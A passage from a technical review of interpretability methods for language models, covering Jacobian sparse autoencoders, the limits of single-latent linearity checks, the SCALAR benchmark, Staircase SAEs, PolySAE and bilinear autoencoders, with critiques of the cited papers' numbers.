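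This need not contradict the failure rate of about 2%, because Farnik and colleagues count pairs of latents, whereas Li counts interventions, each of which can affect every latent in the next layer. If each of 32 output latents independently had a 2.1% chance of dropping out, at least one would do so about half the time. Setting a latent to zero is also usually a bigger change than subtracting 1, and Li's derivatives cover a whole transformer layer, including attention.

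Li corrected most of the error by adding the predicted change to every latent's score, including the inactive ones, and then applying TopK again. On one pair of SAEs for Pythia-70m, this reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121, on a scale where 0 is exact and 1 is no better than predicting no change. The derivatives were therefore fairly accurate, and the error came mainly from assuming that the same latents would stay active. A pair of ReLU SAEs, which have no such jumps, had an error of 0.075 without any correction. The same correction should work for a JSAE, but it needs links to the inactive output latents, which the efficient formula leaves out.

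Surprisingly, the correction made predictions of the language model's behavior less accurate. Li put the predicted latents back into the model and measured its preference for the verb form that agrees with the subject. The average error in this preference was 0.285 with the correction, 0.146 without it, and 0.237 when predicting no change. The latents that enter and leave add up to a change 1.25 to 1.72 times as large as the one in the model's real activations, and a shift in the SAE's reconstruction error cancels the excess. Many of the jumps therefore arise in the SAE's description and have little to do with the model's computation, so a link that fails at the cutoff may still describe the MLP correctly.

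The correction also stops helping when many latents change together. When Li removed all 16 active latents on the Pythia-70m pair, the error was 0.670 with the correction and 0.631 without it.

### The interactions that the check cannot detect

The linearity check has a more basic limit, because it varies only one latent at a time. When s is fixed at 2, for example, the product n·s becomes 2n, a straight line whose slope exactly predicts the effect of any change in n. The same is true of s when n is fixed, so the product passes the check perfectly even though it is purely an interaction.

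A bilinear layer shows what the check leaves out. The following is a derivation, not a result that Farnik and colleagues report. As before, z(b) is the strength of input latent b. Leaving out biases, the interaction tensor gives output latent a, before TopK, the value

p(a) = Σ_b Σ_c b̃(a, b, c) z(b) z(c)

The link from b to a is the derivative

∂p(a)/∂z(b) = 2 Σ_c b̃(a, b, c) z(c)

The link is a weighted sum of the active latents, so it changes with the context. Differentiating again gives

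∂²p(a)/∂z(b)∂z(c) = 2 b̃(a, b, c)

So the links are the Jacobian, and the rate at which they change as other latents change is the interaction tensor (times 2).

If every latent except b is held fixed, the output becomes

p(a) = b̃(a, b, b) z(b)² + 2 z(b) Σ_{c≠b} b̃(a, b, c) z(c) + constant

Only the first term, which describes how b interacts with itself, can make the line curve. All of b's interactions with other latents are in the slope. With 32 active latents, each output latent has 32 self-interactions and 496 interactions between different latents, and the check can detect only the self-interactions. Farnik and colleagues also measured second derivatives and found they were practically zero for most pairs, but these were also taken with respect to a single latent.

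The negation circuit that Pearce and colleagues found in a bilinear model would probably pass the check. In the idealised version described earlier, with negative sentiment held at 1, the output as the negation strength n varies is

−0.02n² + 1.28n − 0.02

This is almost a straight line from n = 0 to n = 5, but its slope of 1.28 comes entirely from the interaction and would be zero if the sentiment were absent.

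Pythia's MLPs aren't bilinear, but the same reasoning applies. Differentiating their link formula with respect to a second latent gives

∂J(a, b)/∂z(c) = Σₕ (e(a)·p(h)) σ″ₕ (w(h)·d(b)) (w(h)·d(c))

as long as the set of active latents stays the same. (As in the link formula, p(h) is neuron h's column of output weights.) Here σ″ is the curvature of the activation function. For GELU it is about 0.80 when a neuron's input is 0, falls to zero at 1.41 and is slightly negative beyond that, so the interactions come mainly from neurons close to their switching point. Computing this for all active latents would give 32 × 32 × 32 = 32,768 numbers per token, compared with 1,024 links. As in the bilinear case, the terms can cancel when b and c are the same latent and add up when they are different.

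Farnik and colleagues showed that most functions from a single input latent to a single output latent in a JSAE are linear. They also describe the whole function between the two sets of latents as approximately linear, but that doesn't follow. For example, the product n·s and the sum 3n + s − 3 are both linear in each input when the other is held fixed. At n = 1 and s = 3, they have the same output and the same derivative with respect to each input. They differ only when both inputs change from those values. At n = 2 and s = 4, the product is 8 and the sum is 7.

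An analyst can therefore use a sparse Jacobian to see which inputs matter on a token, but not how they combine. If an output latent has five strong links, a quadratic function of those five inputs has 15 coefficients in its pair terms, counting squares, and the five Jacobian entries can't determine them.

The penalty limits interactions indirectly. In a bilinear layer, if the link from b to a were zero on every token in a varied enough set, every interaction coefficient for b in a's table would have to be zero. The Jacobians from many tokens together also contain much more information than any single one. In the preliminary note *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) argues that the Jacobian of a single layer, taken as a function of the input, captures much of how the layer works. For a bilinear layer, an analyst could recover the interactions by fitting each link as a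 function of the other latents' strengths across tokens.

Olah also suggests that suppressing some weak links could make the description cleaner without losing anything important. If a feature is spread over ten neurons that also represent other things, the Jacobian should contain one large component for that feature and nine small ones that are side effects of the sharing.

### How much do interactions matter in practice?

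The derivation shows that the check could miss interactions, but not how large those interactions are in a real model. Measuring them requires changing several latents together. Ma and colleagues did this by keeping or removing random subsets of the 16 most active SAE latents on each prompt.

Summing the individual effects left some of the variance in the model's response unexplained in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task, but often not much. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, the median unexplained share was about 2%. Replacing the latents' contributions with randomly rotated versions that spanned the same space raised it to 12%, so the SAE directions made the effects closer to additive.

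A sum can approximate a product fairly well, which makes these percentages easy to misread. If n and s are each switched on or off at random, the best sum for n·s is ½n + ½s − ¼, and it explains two thirds of the variance, so a pure AND of two latents scores only 33%. Compared with that, 2% is still small, and adding up individual effects works well for this task. On average over 18 combinations of model and task, including pair terms raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects from 0.978 to 0.996.

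Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, suggests starting with a sum of individual effects, testing it on new combinations and adding pairwise terms only if the errors require them. In GPT-2 small, predicting how the model chooses between two names required an interaction between two groups of attention heads that push the answer in opposite directions. In Qwen-2.5-7B, however, a sum explained 98.3% of the variance in a test of refusal behaviour, and adding pairwise terms brought no detectable improvement.

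Neither study used JSAEs or looked at a single MLP, so they can't establish how much a JSAE's links leave out. A researcher could test this simply and directly by taking tokens where an output latent has five strong links, removing each of the five inputs on its own, then each of the ten pairs, and comparing the effect of each pair with the sum of its two single effects.

### Interpreting individual links

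The links were hard to interpret even as a list of the inputs that matter. Farnik and colleagues had expected a link to be strong when its two latents were strongly active, but on 10,000 tokens in Pythia-70m, the correlations between link strength and latent activation were mostly around 0.1. An analyst therefore can't find the contexts where a link is strong just by looking for strongly active latents. The derivation makes the low correlations less surprising. In n·s, the link from n is s, which needn't be related to the strength of n, and in a purely linear function the link doesn't vary at all.

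Most pairs of latents also occur together too rarely to study. These are the statistics for JSAEs on 10,000 web documents, counting only tokens where both latents were active:

| MLP | Occurrences, median pair | Occurrences, average | Typical link size | Typical variation between tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m, layer 3 | 3 | 179 | 0.0087 | 0.0022 |
| Pythia-160m, layer 7 | 2 | 63 | 0.0045 | 0.0011 |
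| Pythia-410m, layer 15 | 6 | 119 | 0.00068 | 0.00026 |

(The last two columns are medians over pairs, and the variation is a standard deviation.) The average count is far above the median because a few pairs occur very often. Three occurrences of a pair are too few to tell with confidence when the link is strong or what it does. The links also vary by roughly a quarter to two fifths of their typical size, so they depend on context, although estimates from so few occurrences are rough.

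For the largest model, Farnik and colleagues looked at the 32 pairs with the strongest average links and present five of them:

- Both latents respond to the first part of a negative contraction, such as "didn" in "didn't".
- Both respond to "there" and to verbs such as "may" and "would" after it, though the input latent responds only weakly to "there" itself.
- Both respond weakly to parts of German names.
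- Both respond to "non-".
- Both respond to words about food service.

They call the pairs generally interpretable but say that interpreting them properly is subtle and complex, and leave that to future work. In all five pairs, the two latents respond to much the same thing, so the MLP seems to be strengthening or passing on an existing feature rather than building a new one from several others. None of the five resembles the negation circuit, where two different features produce a third. Another commenter on the announcement noted that matching each output feature to the most similar input feature already explains a good deal, which would make it a useful baseline.

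A strong link doesn't guarantee a large contribution either. In the example with "there was nothing else", the link is 0.335 but the input latent never exceeds 0.57, so it can account for at most about 0.19 of an output latent that reaches 4.7. In an example with "didn't", a link of 0.399 and an input of 19.4 give up to 7.7, which is more than the output latent's maximum of 6.2, so something else must be reducing the output. Ranking pairs by link strength puts these two cases close together, even though the second input can contribute far more.

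The team that designed the method produced all these results, although Fillingham and colleagues have since compared JSAEs with other SAEs in toy models. One reader of the announcement wrote that the paper would have been much stronger with a clear win on some measure of interpretability or a compelling example. Farnik completely agreed, and said the team could have done much more with more engineering time.

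## Do other training methods give sparser or richer interactions?

Farnik and colleagues judged their Jacobian penalty mainly by the Jacobian itself. A more independent test is to cut the weak links and see whether the model behaves the same. In November 2025, Fillingham and colleagues published SCALAR, a benchmark that runs this test, and used it to compare JSAEs with ordinary TopK SAEs and their own design.

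### Cutting links in order of importance

SCALAR scores every link between two SAEs at different points in a model. It uses integrated gradients, which averages the derivative along a straight path from zero to the current latents and multiplies that average by the input latent's value. For n·s at n = s = 1, the derivative with respect to n rises from 0 to 1 along the path, so its average is ½. Each input scores ½, and the scores add up to the output of 1, which avoids the double counting of ordinary gradient attribution. Fillingham and colleagues computed the scores at 576 places in the training text and combined them into one number per link.

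They then keep only the most important links. For each output latent, they switch off every input latent whose link to it was cut, rerun the part of the model between the two SAEs, and record the output latent's value. They run the rest of the model from these recorded values and use KL divergence to measure how far its predictions move from the original ones (zero means no change). Repeating this with 35 different numbers of links gives a curve, and the SCALAR score is the area under it. A lower score is better because it means the model needs fewer links to behave normally.

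The area is a rough measure of how readable a circuit is. Its horizontal axis shows the number of links on a linear scale, so 90% of the axis covers circuits that keep more than a tenth of all links, far more than anyone would read. Reconstruction errors also raise the score, because the model runs on the SAEs' reconstructions even when no links are removed.

### An independent test of JSAEs

The test model was tiny, with four layers and 216,000 parameters, and processed Shakespeare one character at a time. Each SAE had 512 latents, so there were 262,144 (512 × 512) possible links across an MLP.

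| MLP | TopK score | JSAE score | JSAE compared with TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 977 | 6,860 | 602% worse |
| Layer 1 | 55,500 | 41,900 | 25% better |
| Layer 2 | 157,000 | 142,000 | 10% better |
| Layer 3 | 135,000 | 154,000 | 14% worse |
| Total | 348,000 | 345,000 | 1% better |

The total improvement from JSAEs is about 1.1%, well within the measurement error, rather than the 8.54% that Fillingham and colleagues report. Their table gives the first two layers in tens of thousands and the last two in hundreds of thousands, and the 8.54% results from adding the printed numbers without converting them to the same units. Even the 1.1% is biased in the JSAEs' favor, because the researchers tried 12 penalty strengths for each layer and kept the one with the best SCALAR score.

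The overall tie combines two larger, opposing effects. In an appendix, the researchers compared the cut model with the model running on complete SAE reconstructions, which removes most of the reconstruction error from the score. The strongest penalty lowered this score by 91% in layer 2, but the ordinary score for the same JSAEs was 2.6 times as high as for TopK SAEs. The penalty therefore concentrated the computation in fewer links but damaged the reconstructions. In layer 3, every penalty strength made both scores worse. The researchers suggest that some layers may be less suited to this kind of sparsity, or that they did not find the right setting.

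### Why JSAEs stayed at the MLP

A transformer block also contains normalisation and attention, and Fillingham and colleagues could not train JSAEs effectively across one. Normalisation makes every output depend on every input, so its full Jacobian has d² entries per token for a model with d activations. At the size of GPT-2 small, that is about 2.4 gigabytes for a text of 1,024 tokens. (They give 768 megabytes, which doesn't match their own formula.)

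This obstacle may be avoidable because training doesn't need the full table. To find the effect of normalisation on one decoder direction, software can subtract the direction's mean, subtract its component along the normalised activations, and rescale the result. That takes little compute for the few latents active on a token.

Attention greatly increases the number of possible links, even between active latents alone. With 10 active latents per token, a text of 1,024 tokens has 102,400 possible links across an MLP. With attention, each token can also depend on every earlier token, which raises the number to about 52 million. Applying a penalty would require computing these links at every training step or estimating them from a sample.

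### Staircase SAEs

Staircase SAEs don't use the Jacobian. A transformer's residual connections carry many features unchanged from layer to layer, but separately trained SAEs may represent the same feature with one latent in one layer and three in the next. An analyst then sees three links, even though the model only carried one feature forward.

Fillingham and colleagues therefore let later SAEs reuse earlier latents. The SAE at the first point has one chunk of latents, and the SAE at each later point has all the earlier chunks plus a new one. The SAEs share the weights of each chunk but have separate biases, so a layer can switch off unneeded latents. This adds only about 1.5% to the number of parameters. At any layer, 55–75% of the active latents came from earlier chunks.

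The drawback is that the dictionaries grow with depth, and so does the number of possible links. The researchers therefore report both an absolute score, which is the area under the curve, and a relative score, which is that area divided by the number of possible links. Across whole transformer blocks, they report that Staircase SAEs were 63% better than TopK SAEs on the relative score and 29% worse on the absolute one. These totals contain the same unit error. Correcting it widens the gap to 72% better and 64% worse.

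| Transformer block | Possible links, compared with TopK | Absolute score | Relative score | Relative score if the two curves were identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 7% better | 53% better | 50% better |
| 1 | 6 times | 65% worse | 73% better | 83% better |
| 2 | 12 times | 107% worse | 83% better | 92% better |
| 3 | 20 times | 126% worse | 89% better | 95% better |

The last column follows from the definition of the relative score. If a Staircase pair and a TopK pair had the same curve, the Staircase pair would still have the better relative score, because its area is divided by a larger number. Staircase SAEs did better than this only in the first block. The curves also stop at 262,144 links for both designs, while the relative score in the last block divides by all 5.2 million links.

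An analyst has to read the links that matter, however many others were possible, so the absolute score is more relevant than the relative one. Fillingham and colleagues also acknowledge that adding inactive latents can inflate the relative score. There is still a case for some correction, since an absolute score can favour a small dictionary with dense links. A more direct measure would be the number of links needed to keep the KL divergence below a fixed level.

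The same problem affects their test on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. With SAEs placed before and after three of its MLPs, Staircase SAEs did 38.7% better than TopK SAEs on the relative score and 23% worse on the absolute one. The Staircase SAEs had twice as many possible links, so they would have done 50% better on the relative score even if the absolute curves had been identical. The test used three prompts and kept at most a million of the roughly 604 million links between the TopK SAEs.

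Sharing latents doesn't seem to make them harder to understand. In a blinded comparison of 1,000 latents of each kind from GPT-2 small, human raters preferred the TopK latent 348 times and the Staircase latent 342 times, and had no preference 310 times. Like the JSAE ratings, this comparison doesn't test the links.

### Predicting the next layer's latents

*Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, November 2026) proposed training each layer's latents to predict those of the next layer. At each layer, an encoder turns the model's activations into 32 active latents. A decoder uses them to predict the next layer's activations, and the next layer's encoder turns that prediction into latents. The loss is the squared difference between these latents and the ones computed from the real activations.

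Training has two phases. In the first, each layer uses 64 active latents and learns to predict the next layer's ordinary activations. In the second, the number of active latents drops to 32 and training works backwards from the output. The last layer learns to preserve the model's predictions, the layer before it learns to predict the last layer's latents, and so on down to the input. On GPT-2 Large this took 3.2 hours, compared with 2.1 for ordinary SAEs.

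The links are fixed numbers, found by multiplying one layer's decoder by the next layer's encoder. On average over eight models, each latent's five strongest links made up 54% of the total weight of its links. In ordinary SAEs, they made up between 20% and 24%, depending on the model.

This number needs careful interpretation because training can produce concentrated links that don't correspond to much in the model. As a control, Kaneko and colleagues also trained an unrestricted table to map one layer's latents directly to the next layer's. It reached 77%, yet it predicted the next layer's latent scores no better than assuming that nothing changes between layers.

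Steering is a more independent test. The researchers identified latents associated with positive sentiment or truthful answers, strengthened or weakened them during generation, and measured the effect. They let each method change the model's predictions by the same amount, so that stronger interventions wouldn't have an advantage. Sparse-to-sparse learning did best in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, and was significantly better than all seven alternatives in 12 of them. On GPT-2 Large, it shifted the probability of positive sentiment by 0.197, compared with 0.178 for the best alternative.

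The truthfulness results are harder to judge because the gain on GPT-2 Large is given as 0.498, without a unit. If that is a fraction of the questions, the gain is about 50 percentage points, which is implausibly large for such an old model. If it is in percentage points, the gain is less than one of the 163 test questions.

Steering also tests whether the latents are useful, and useful latents could still have the wrong links. The evidence on the links is preliminary. One language model described 50 latents and the strongest target of each, and another judged whether the two descriptions meant the same thing. It judged that they did for 72% of pairs, compared with 48% for SAEs trained to preserve the model's output and 2% for random pairs.

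Most of these links join two versions of the same feature, like the JSAE pairs that Farnik and colleagues presented. The method is well suited to following a feature through several layers, but less so to showing how two features make a third, because the latents' contributions to the next layer are simply added together before TopK selects which latents stay on.

### Making the model itself sparse

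Researchers can also make interactions sparser by changing the model instead of the dictionary. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code with as few as one in 1,000 weights nonzero. Their circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with the same loss, and the circuit that chooses the right closing quotation mark needs only nine connections. But such models take 100 to 1,000 times more compute than dense models of similar ability. Sparse attention is much easier to add to an existing model. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo until only 0.22% and 0.44% of the attention connections between tokens remained. The loss rose only from 3.48 to about 3.50 for GPT-2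 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 for OLMo, and circuits for particular tasks had up to 97 times fewer connections. The method leaves the MLPs as dense as before, so it doesn't simplify the interactions inside them.

### Products inside the dictionary

Two other designs add interactions instead of removing links. They put products into the dictionary for a single point in the network, so they describe how the activations there are composed, not what a layer computes. Suppose the activations after layer 5 contain a "not bad" direction with strength n·s, and layer 6 passes it on unchanged. A dictionary with products could recover n·s after both layers, although layer 6 multiplied nothing. If layer 6 were bilinear, its interaction matrix for that direction would have a zero for the pair n and s.

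Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, keep the ordinary SAE encoder but give the decoder a direction for every pair and every triple of latents, as well as the usual one for each latent:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ zᵢ aᵢ + λ₂ Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢ zⱼ bᵢⱼ + (terms for triples)

Here zᵢ is the strength of latent i, aᵢ is its direction, bᵢⱼ is the direction for latents i and j together, and λ₂ is a learned weight. The PolySAE paper's main example is "Starbucks". An ordinary SAE can give the company its own latent, or it can use latents for "star" and "coffee", but then a mention of the company looks the same as a text that merely mentions both. PolySAE can keep the two latents and add a third direction when both are active.

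With 16,384 latents there are 134 million pairs, too many for each to have a direction of its own. PolySAE builds them all from about 64 shared directions:

bᵢⱼ = Σᵣ u(i, r) u(j, r) c(r)

Each latent has a weight u for every shared direction c. A pair uses a shared direction strongly only if both of its latents have large weights on it. On GPT-2 small, this scheme adds about 3% more parameters. Because the directions are shared, pairs can't vary independently, so unrelated pairs with similar weights get similar directions.

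Koromilas and colleagues trained PolySAE versions of three kinds of SAE on four language models. They tested the latents by using only the most informative one to classify texts, for example by language or topic. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose by about 8 points on average. The gain was about 12 points on GPT-2 small but only 3 on Gemma-2-2B, the largest and most recent model.

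The products may not have caused this improvement. PolySAE can do everything an ordinary SAE can, so if activations contain many products, it should reconstruct them better. But its reconstruction error was higher in seven of the 12 comparisons, lower in three and equal in two. Another change, forcing the latents' weights u for different shared directions to be orthogonal, added 2.9 points by itself on GPT-2 small. The ablation starts from a decoder that already has products, so it can't separate their contribution from that of the rest of the design.

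The paper's other evidence has similar gaps:

- The strength of a pair's interaction had almost no correlation (0.06) with how often its latents were active together. For the covariance of ordinary SAE latents, the figure was 0.82. The interactions therefore aren't just counts of what occurs together, but random numbers would also have a correlation near zero.
- GPT-4o-mini rated 70,000 pairs on how well the interaction matched the concept that its two latents would suggest. About 12% scored above 0.9. This is a large number of candidates, but it also means that most of the interactions had no clear interpretation.
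- In a steering test with 27 combined concepts, PolySAE did better than an ordinary SAE on 21. For "Canada" and "oil", it made GPT-2 name the Keystone XL pipeline. However, the researchers added the two latents' own directions, aᵢ + aⱼ, and left out the interaction direction bᵢⱼ. The result suggests that PolySAE has better single latents, and doesn't test the interactions.

### Bilinear autoencoders

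PolySAE's latents are still linear measurements of the activations. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026) makes the latents quadratic. Each latent computes z = xᵀWx from the activation vector x and a symmetric matrix W, the same formula as one output of a bilinear layer. An analyst can therefore find W's eigenvectors from the weights alone.

The autoencoder rebuilds xxᵀ, the table of products of every pair of activations, instead of x. For a model with 1,024 activations this table has about a million entries per token, but training never has to write it out. If K is the table of overlaps between the latents' own tables, the squared error is

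‖xxᵀ − X̂‖² = zᵀKz − 2‖z‖² + ‖x‖⁴

where X̂ is the reconstruction, and software can compute K directly from the weights. As in a bilinear layer without biases, x and −x look identical, so the autoencoder can't distinguish a feature from its opposite.

Dooms and colleagues compared three versions on the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 model. Each latent in the atomic version is essentially one squared projection, (w·x)². Each composite latent combines a small selection of these squares, and each quadratic latent can combine all of them. The quadratic version had the lowest error in every layer tested, followed by the composite, then the atomic. Five dimensions were enough to describe most composite latents, while most quadratic latents used nearly all the available dimensions. As with the digit classifier, readable patterns depended on a training choice that favoured them.

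The composite version also reconstructed most layers better than an ordinary TopK SAE. But the SAE could use only 32 latents per token, while the bilinear autoencoders' sparsity penalty favours latents that respond strongly to few tokens but doesn't set weaker activations to zero.

Some composite latents cover related meanings that an ordinary SAE might split up. One responds to references to the United States, with separate clusters for the tokens in "U.S.". Another is positive for "for instance" and "for example" and negative for other uses of "for". Around 10% of the latents respond to so much text that the researchers call them uninteresting.

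Like those of ordinary SAEs, the individual latents are not very stable. They agreed by 15–50% between autoencoders that differed only in the strength of the sparsity penalty. But the patterns that all the latents covered together agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. Dooms and colleagues did not test whether removing these latents changes the model's behaviour, and leave this to future work.
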